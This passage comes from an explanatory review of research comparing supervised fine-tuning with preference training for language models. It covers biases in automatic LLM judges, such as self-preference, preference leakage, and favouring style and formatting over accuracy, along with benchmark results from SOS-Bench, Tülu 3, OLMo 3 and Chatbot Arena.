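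A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers a better explanation for that case. It predicts that if the preferred answers are fixed and the student writes the rejected ones during training, DPO approximates SFT on the preferred answers. GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answer to the student's in most pairs, so DPO would have taught roughly what SFT on GPT-4's answers teaches. Sharma and colleagues generated the student's answers before DPO began and did not update them, so the theorem applies only approximately.

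The benefit of AI feedback also depended on the student model. GPT-4's feedback hardly helped Llama 7B, which reached a win rate of 45.0%, while Mistral 7B reached 71.1%. To test whether Llama's own answers were the problem, the researchers swapped the two students' preference data. Llama rose only to 47.6% with Mistral's pairs, and Mistral fell only to 68.5% with Llama's. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. A student's gain from feedback therefore seems to depend more on its base model than on which student wrote the answers the critic judged.

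### Did GPT-4 favour the models that imitated it?

GPT-4 both gave the feedback and judged the final answers, so the test should have favoured the models trained on feedback, and Sharma and colleagues were surprised that SFT did so well. But GPT-4 also wrote the example answers used to train the most successful SFT models, and a model used as a judge may favour answers that resemble its own.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for the answers' true quality, and counts any excess as bias.

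In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that this still overstates the bias. A judge that answered a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, and could pick its own by mistake. For each inferior answer by the judge, they found an equally poor one by another model and checked how often the judge picked that instead. On average, such errors accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

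On AlpacaEval, however, some of the bias remained, and it grew with the size of the judge. When Qwen 2.5 7B had given the worse answer, it voted for that answer with an average probability of 37.6%, but only 4.9 points were specific to its own answers. The 32-billion-parameter version made fewer mistakes, and its figures were 22.3% and 11.9 points. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persisted when judges scored answers against a checklist, and that it was stronger for answers the judge recognised as its own.

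In Sharma and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4 judged the answers of student models that had learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. The title refers to a judge giving a student inflated scores because the judge is the student's teacher or a model closely related to that teacher. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two base models on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students against one another.

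For two teachers *i* and *j*, let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of *i*. The leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-\mathrm{A}_i}{\mathrm{A}_i}+\frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-\mathrm{A}_j}{\mathrm{A}_j}\right]$$

where A is a student's average win rate over the two judges. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges agree about the students, it is zero. The average scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard were:

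| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the problem as widespread, but all the large scores involve Gemini. The score measures only how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which one is biased. The table would look much the same if Gemini favoured its own students and the other two were neutral, or if GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences. That makes it hard to say how much GPT-4 favours its own students.

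The students seem to pick up mostly style. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic or formatting habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%.

In a further experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the strong models wrote the answers for SFT. It was 5.2% when the students were first trained by SFT on human-written examples and the strong models only judged pairs of the students' answers for DPO. A student trained on a strong model's choices has none of that model's answers to copy habits from. If two students are otherwise equal, these scores correspond to each judge preferring its own student 62% and 53% of the time.

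GPT-4 therefore probably favoured the students trained on its answers more than those trained on its feedback. Based on the scores above, this would give SFT a net advantage of about nine points, enough to make it appear tied with AI feedback when it was actually worse. The estimate is rough, because the models were different and the bias may have been mainly Gemini's. Using Claude as the judge in a second set of runs did not solve the problem, because Claude was also the teacher in those runs. Human judges, or a model unrelated to either teacher, could have settled the question.

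This bias is less of a concern for the finding that feedback added little after SFT on GPT-4's answers, because both groups of student models had learned from GPT-4's text. A bias toward its style should have helped both.

### AlpacaFarm: a gain with human judges

A year earlier, the Stanford study *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) had reported a clear gain from preference training over SFT. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 machine-written examples. Crowd workers then compared pairs of the model's answers to 10,000 other instructions. The researchers used these choices for RLHF with PPO, on 20,000 further prompts without answers. The test used 805 instructions and the same opponent, DaVinci003, but crowd workers judged the answers.

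| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, then on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, then on the reward model's top picks | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, then PPO with GPT-4's preferences | 50% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples, then PPO with people's preferences | 55.1% |

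The gain from 44.3% to 55.1% is too large to be chance. In two of the other rows, adding more examples of the same kind did not help, and neither did SFT on the answer that crowd workers had preferred in each pair. So PPO's lead does not come only from access to the preference data. Some of the lead may reflect length, since PPO's answers were longer and the crowd workers liked long answers.

This result fits Sharma and colleagues' explanation better than it first seems. The examples came from Alpaca, which they list among the datasets made with the relatively weak GPT-3.5 models, so AlpacaFarm also combined a weak teacher with a better critic. It included no model trained on GPT-4's answers, so it can't show whether better examples would have closed the gap. All its models began with the same kind of SFT data, so a judge's preference for one teacher's answers would not have affected the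 comparison. Dubois and colleagues noticed that their automatic judges preferred answers from their own model, and used the same training data for every method partly for this reason.

The base models and algorithms make the two studies harder to reconcile. AlpacaFarm gained nearly 11 points with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but a model of the same size and family hardly improved with GPT-4's feedback in the later study. AlpacaFarm used PPO, while Sharma and colleagues used DPO. When Sharma and colleagues tried PPO on Mistral 7B, it raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They suspect PPO did worse because their limited computing budget let them test only a few settings and train only a small set of added parameters.

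People were the judges, so the 50% for PPO with GPT-4's preferences is good evidence that AI feedback can improve a model in ways that people notice, even if human feedback improved it more.

### Why human feedback may be different

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT is enough when people supply the data. Labellers who must write thousands of detailed answers may not do their best or know enough, but they can still reward a better answer when a model produces one. Human labellers are therefore often better at judging answers than at writing them, which favours preference training. InstructGPT's example answers were short, which is consistent with this explanation.

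For a language model, judging answers may be harder than writing them. A model can write a long answer as easily as a short one, but to judge a pair it has to read both answers, which can take more computation than writing one. Language models are also often better at writing answers than at tasks such as picking the best one. RLHF may succeed with human labellers because they find judging easier than writing, but that argument is weaker when GPT-4 does both jobs.

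However, the model giving feedback does not have to be stronger than the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that in Lee and colleagues' experiments, AI feedback improved an SFT model even when the labelling model was no larger.

### Later comparisons

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment exactly with newer models and an independent judge. The closest one, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and trained it further with either DPO or more SFT. For DPO, it simply treated a larger Qwen 2.5 model's answer as better than a smaller one's. It compared the results by average score on 11 benchmarks, nearly all with answers that a program can check.

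DPO on pairs from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4. Without AlpacaEval 2, the one benchmark that depends on a judge's preference, the gain is still more than four points. DPO also produced a larger gain than SFT on the answers of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Geng and colleagues point out that this comparison may be unfair to SFT, because the starting model had already trained on strong examples, including some from GPT-4o. For each model that wrote the preferred answers, they also reported only the best of the available preference datasets, which makes DPO look better.

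Even so, this result is awkward for Sharma and colleagues because the starting model had already imitated a strong teacher, and preference training on the answers of much weaker models still helped. GPT-4o's judgments do not explain the gain, since using them to pick the better answer, instead of always preferring the larger model's, gave about the same average (62.9).

A small experiment in the same paper suggests how a student can learn from models no better than itself. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to the one with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. DPO had trained it to write more headings, and it went far beyond the number in any example. The bandit doesn't capture this extrapolation, because it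 treats each answer separately and only reweights answers the student already gives. Extrapolation can also go wrong. Geng and colleagues found that DPO lowered the benchmark average when the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions.

A more recent comparison uses no judge. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares SFT on a teacher's correct maths solutions with DPO, which trains the student to prefer those solutions to incorrect ones. On the MATH500 benchmark, DPO matched or beat SFT for most students. But it left Gemma 2 2B close to its base accuracy, and with one of two teachers it did worse than SFT for another small model. These students initially gave the correct solutions a low probability, and a round of SFT before DPO helped them. This agrees with the bandit argument, since preference training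 needs a student that already has some chance of giving good answers.

The teacher's own preference training can also affect how well the student does. Mistral's technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), found that a teacher trained on human preferences produced better students than one trained with SFT alone. Some of the success of the SFT students that learned from GPT-4 may therefore be due to OpenAI's RLHF. Mistral still added preference training after SFT from a strong teacher, using an online form of DPO in which the student keeps generating new pairs as it improves. This matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which is the kind of DPO Sharma and colleagues used in all their DPO runs.

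## Automatic judges against tests with known answers: the SOS-Bench study

Geng and colleagues scored their models mainly on benchmarks a program can mark, while Sharma and colleagues relied on an automatic judge, so part of their disagreement may come from the difference in tests. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) scored the same models both ways. In their most striking case, DPO more than doubled a model's score from the judge, while its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell slightly. They concluded that automatic judges give style more weight than factuality and safety, which later evidence supports better than their other conclusion, that DPO reduces a model's knowledge somewhat in exchange for modest gains elsewhere.

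### The same models, scored twice

For the tests with known answers, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (short for Substance Outweighs Style), which has about 152,000 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Judging by the published error margins, every question probably counts equally, which gives the largest tests most of the weight. The category names are loose descriptions. About 83% of the "world knowledge" questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 45% of the safety questions.

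The preference test was Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own answer to each prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4, once in each order. The score is the tested model's win rate.

The researchers applied DPO to versions of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT on three different datasets. All the preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which a language model scored the answers.

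| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu SFT, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie SFT, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat SFT, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The 95% margins are about 0.5 points for world knowledge, 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety. World knowledge fell by more than chance in all three cases, though never by more than two points. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from chance. Safety clearly improved only for Magpie. Judged by the last column alone, DPO would look like a great success.

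The UltraChat figures are less reliable than the others because Feuer and colleagues report different values elsewhere in the paper. There, the SFT version has a judge's score of 4.4 instead of 9.2, and the safety score after DPO is 46.8 instead of 48.5. If 46.8 is correct, DPO slightly reduced safety instead of slightly improving it.

The judge and the benchmarks also disagreed about models trained only with SFT. Magpie's SFT model scored lower than Tulu's on all three groups of benchmarks, yet the judge gave it more than four times Tulu's score. An existing chat model had generated the Magpie examples, so SFT may have copied a style that judges like, as it did in the ChatGPT imitations that Gudibande and colleagues tested.

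Feuer and colleagues also tried other preference methods on the UltraChat model:

| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| RDPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

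The judge's ranking of the five preference methods is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on world knowledge, with only KTO and ORPO out of order. ORPO kept all of the SFT model's world knowledge, so preference training does not have to reduce it. However, ORPO did worse than the SFT model on safety, and no method improved on the SFT model in every area.

### What moved the judge

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its instructions so that it compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They tested four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and checked how closely the score on each criterion followed the overall score across the models being judged. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness,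 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

The correlation of 0.999 does not show that style decided the verdicts. A factor analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements implies that its style and correctness scores for the same answer had a correlation of about 0.8. GPT-4o seems to have given the answers it preferred high scores for nearly everything, and of those scores, the one for style may have been closest to a general impression. The low figure for safety is also hard to interpret, because Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical and most models received nearly the same safety score.

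The judge clearly did not apply the style criteria in its instructions, which were to reward a conversational tone and mark down "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". When asked about building a chatbot that could read two kinds of file, the top-scoring model tested, Magpie with DPO, began "What a fantastic idea!", listed more than 20 points under bold headings, and ended by wishing the user good luck.

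In a second experiment, the researchers altered that model's answers and measured how much of its score it lost. They changed one important fact in each answer by hand, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the originals in other ways.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

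A model that scored 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an error, and to less than 2 if its tone were sarcastic. It is worrying that the judge penalizes sarcasm so much more than errors, because people often use assistants to learn facts they cannot check.

The comparison is uneven, though. In the published example of an error, one bullet point out of more than 20 recommends that the data should *not* have a consistent format. The sarcastic version changes almost every line, and GPT-4o-mini had instructions to make it rude and to try to annoy the reader. Human judges might well penalize that as severely, but none were asked. Shortening could also remove useful content. The published shortened example no longer explains what each suggested tool for reading PDFs is for. A fairer test would have varied the number of factual errors until they pervaded the answers as much as the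 sarcasm did. The 13% still shows that this judge (GPT-4o-mini, chosen to save money) often missed a planted mistake or forgave it.

Some decorations helped, but another model's score fell by about half when real but loosely relevant references were added to its answers. The judge often called these citations unnecessary.

### Two families of benchmarks

Feuer and colleagues also compared the scores of eight leading models on four public leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench use questions with known answers, Chatbot Arena uses public votes, and Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge.

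| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Leaderboards of the same kind agree best, as one would expect if preference and correctness are partly separate qualities. The automatic judge also agrees with the known-answer tests less than the human voters do. But these correlations are uncertain because they come from only eight models. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.51 is about −0.3 to 0.9, and the interval for 0.81 starts at about 0.25. All eight models were also strong, and correlations tend to be lower among models of similar quality than across the full range.

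In another check, the researchers replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the judge's scores depend little on the subject. It could also mean the better models were better at both kinds of question. Changing the judge's instructions or the opposing model had a larger effect.

### How far the conclusion reaches

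The DPO results come from 8-billion-parameter models and a single preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with no human feedback. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that model size and the choice of dataset could matter. UltraFeedback pairs the best of four answers with one of the other three at random, so the two may be almost equally good. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied only the rule for choosing pairs. Results after DPO depended heavily on the rule, and choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The loss of knowledge in the SOS-Bench study may therefore be due more to UltraFeedback's pairs than to DPO.

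The error margins also leave out variation between training runs. In Feuer and colleagues' comparison, two models that different teams had trained on UltraChat averaged 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench. A small difference in world knowledge between one SFT model and one DPO model could partly reflect this kind of variation, though the fall in all three pairs makes it less likely to be the whole explanation.

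The study uses world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, but it is a poor one. The study is right that a model cannot tell the truth if it does not know it. However, a model that knows a great deal can still mislead, and one that admits ignorance is being honest even though a multiple-choice test marks it wrong. A drop from 23.6% to 21.8% on exam questions and puzzles therefore gives a developer very little evidence about whether users can trust what the model says.

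SOS-Bench may also miss much of what preference training is meant to improve. Most InstructGPT prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and SOS-Bench hardly tests either. If DPO made explanations clearer or better suited to the reader, the judge's score might reflect the improvement, but the benchmark scores would not. The study shows that a judge's score cannot replace a test of knowledge, but a test of knowledge is not enough on its own either.

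The other main finding is that SFT improves most with more data and more varied prompts. A model trained on 400,000 maths examples scored 3.3% on SOS-Bench's maths tests, while one trained on 106,000 general examples scored 3.5%. The best general models scored up to 13.8%. However, at least one of them, Bagel, had also received preference training, so the table supporting this claim does not isolate the effect of SFT.

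### Which scores move at which stage

Open recipes that publish a score after every stage give a broader test. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on pairs that a language model had judged, then RLVR on maths problems and on instructions a program can check.

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | 70B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
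|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (automatic judge) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
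| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

As in the SOS-Bench study, the judged score moved most at the DPO stage, by 21 to 23 points. The full set has twelve benchmarks, including HumanEval+, a stricter version of the coding test. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for about 43% of the rise in their average at 8B and 54% at 70B. If a developer reports only the average, the judge affects the reported gain far more than one test in twelve would suggest.

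The known-answer tests did not follow the SOS-Bench pattern, and a single trade-off between knowledge and style does not fit all the results. MMLU rose after DPO at both sizes, and in the 405-billion-parameter version it rose from 84.4 to 86.6. TruthfulQA and MATH rose by about nine to twelve points. PopQA was flat or slightly down, and safety fell by more than five points, whereas in the SOS-Bench study it had been stable or better. At 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4.

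RLVR had little effect except on the skills it targeted. Its reward did not depend on style, and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by no more than 1.6 points at any model size.

OLMo 3's developers used more reinforcement learning and got much larger effects. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter chat (Instruct) and long-reasoning (Think) versions, with the final scores from release 3.1. IFBench resembles IFEval but tests kinds of instruction that the developers kept out of training.

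| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Think: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (automatic judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 56.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
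| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

In the Think model, reinforcement learning doubled the IFBench score and added seven points on competition maths, but it erased the entire gain from DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so the judge rated the finished model no higher than the SFT version. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeat runs of AlpacaEval typically vary by about 1.2 points, so the 9.5-point fall is too large to be noise. The PopQA score also rose with DPO and then fell, and those changes are real too, since repeat runs vary by less than 0.2 points.

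In this last stage, about a fifth of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts were general chat, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the answers to them. When the developers trained only on checkable instructions, IFEval scores rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. Mixing in the other kinds of prompt prevented most of that trade-off, so the judged prompts seem to have limited the drop in AlpacaEval.

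DPO almost tripled the Instruct model's AIME score, a gain that is hard to attribute to style. But the developers built the Instruct model from the Think model's SFT version, which solved 66% of the same problems, and SFT for short chat answers cut that to 8%. DPO may have partly restored a skill the model already had, helped by longer answers, since Ettinger and colleagues note that maths scores rise with answer length.

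To separate the stages, they also trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without each one, and averaged ten known-answer benchmarks:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so the gains from the two stages were mostly separate. These are single runs, but the results don't depend on a judge's preferences.

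The closest to a matched comparison in the same report started from an earlier 7B SFT model with an average of 70.3. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5 and reduced scores on all ten benchmarks. DPO instead raised the average to 72.9 by training the model to prefer those same answers to ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Its gains were largest on maths and code, while instruction following fell by 4.5 points. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the Qwen answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them made it worse. DPO also had the rejected answers to learn from and, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment, started from a model that had already had extensive SFT, so the result is little help in deciding which method to use first. It is still much better evidence for preference training than a higher AlpacaEval score.

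Scores on tests with known answers can also mislead. Both teams used many of these benchmarks to choose their data and checkpoints, so the published stages are the ones that scored well. Tülu 3's training included almost 30,000 examples built around the 25 kinds of instruction that IFEval tests. A model can get better at a benchmark's particular instructions without getting better at following instructions in general. After SFT, the OLMo Instruct model scored 87.7% on IFEval but only 29.7% on IFBench, though IFBench may also be harder.

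### Are newer judges better?

Judges have improved since GPT-4 Turbo, but they still favor formatted answers. Soumik had five models judge pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. A score of +1 would mean that the judge always chose the formatted answer, and 0 would mean that it had no preference.

| Judge | Preference for formatting |
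|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to measure people's preference for formatting precisely, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the judges favor it more than people do. For all five judges, formatting affected the choice far more than the order of the answers did.

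Formatting matters so much because it is one of the main ways chat models differ. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 recent models on 25 features. On their scale, 1 means two models differ no more than repeated answers from one model do, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly chosen answers. The score was 0.91 for overall meaning but 0.24 for the use of headings and 0.10 for closing phrases. In the two training pipelines they followed stage by stage, a model's conventions appeared during SFT, and preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. A judge that favours certain formatting can therefore distort comparisons between two SFT models as well as between SFT and RLHF.

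Researchers disagree about position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Soumik found almost none. Norman and colleagues collected 541,000 judgements from 21 models and found that judges which gave the same verdict every time often had a severe position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, is perfectly consistent. They also found that a judge's rank could change by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

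A third study supports the less comforting view. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o judge every pair in both orders, and its choice changed on 58.3% of AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of Arena-Hard pairs. Pure guessing would not explain the first figure. If a judge picks answer A with probability *p* whatever the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability

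$$2p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so a rate above one half means that position itself affected the choice. The instructions asked for a bare verdict without any reasoning and did not allow ties, which probably made matters worse. Judging both orders, as Arena-Hard does, cancels a constant preference for one position but leaves fewer pairs with a clear winner.

Even strong judges have other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for a dozen, including the effects of length and appeals to authority, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a leading open reward model were highly susceptible to several. It measured accuracy on unaltered pairs of answers separately, because a judge can do well on those and still be easy to mislead.

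One common remedy is a panel of judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, along with accuracy, resistance to bias and a record of how each verdict was reached. In the SOS-Bench study, all four judges' overall scores followed style almost perfectly, so a vote among them would not have removed that pattern.

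Feuer and colleagues recommend explicit criteria and narrower tests. Their own experiment shows the limits of explicit criteria, since the judges had them and still applied their own weights. A developer could combine the marks for each criterion using fixed weights instead of asking for an overall verdict. This would help only if the marks were independent, and GPT-4o's marks for style and correctness largely were not.

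Liu and colleagues propose AlignEval, which scores a model on how well it judges other models' answers instead of on its own answers. The model compares pairs of answers, and its score is how often it agrees with an existing set of preferences. Among 15 models, the better judges also tended to write answers that GPT-4o preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval after the removal of pairs on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent judgments. Combined with IFEval, AlignEval had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena across 23 models.

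AlignEval has the advantage that a model cannot raise its score by adding headings or flattering the user. But the method still rewards agreement with the reference judge, so a model that shares the judge's preference for formatting will do well. It is also unclear whether AlignEval would work for comparing SFT with RLHF. The correlations come from models of many sizes and families, and the more capable models are likely to be better at both writing and judging. Two checkpoints of one model might write very differently but judge almost identically, and AlignEval would then miss the difference that the comparison was meant to measure.

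## Chatbot Arena: what public votes reward

Chatbot Arena, a public voting website that opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. These votes avoid the quirks of an automatic judge, but the ranking compares finished products, so it is a poor guide to whether RLHF works better than SFT. The votes are better evidence of what people reward in an answer. According to the most detailed estimates so far, accuracy matters most to voters, but a longer answer with a minor error can still beat a perfect one.

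### From votes to ratings

The site chooses two models to answer a visitor's prompt and labels them only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation and then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Voting is optional. The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes on named models do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so voters can't reward a company for its reputation. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues analysed the first 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and found that they agreed well with experts' ratings.

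Arena ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, estimating a strength β for each model rather than a score for each answer. The published ratings put these strengths on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time, 100 points 64% and 400 points 91%. The method can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never matched against each other.

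That comparison is reliable only if conditions stay the same, and Arena's prompts have changed a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. It also simulated four models that competed mostly on one kind of task and then mostly on another. Retiring one model halfway produced a completely different final ranking. The example is extreme, since one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Arena reweights votes to correct for how often each model appears, but reweighting can't supply votes on prompts that a retired model never received.

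### Taking style out of the rating

In August 2024 the site's organisers, then a research group called LMSYS, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their answer, which was to add terms to the regression for the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

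Here *f* is the amount of a feature in an answer, such as its number of tokens, and γ is the weight voters give it. Dividing by the sum makes the same difference count for more when answers are short. The ratio is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The style-controlled ranking uses the β values from this regression.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. These are some of the changes in rank:

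| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

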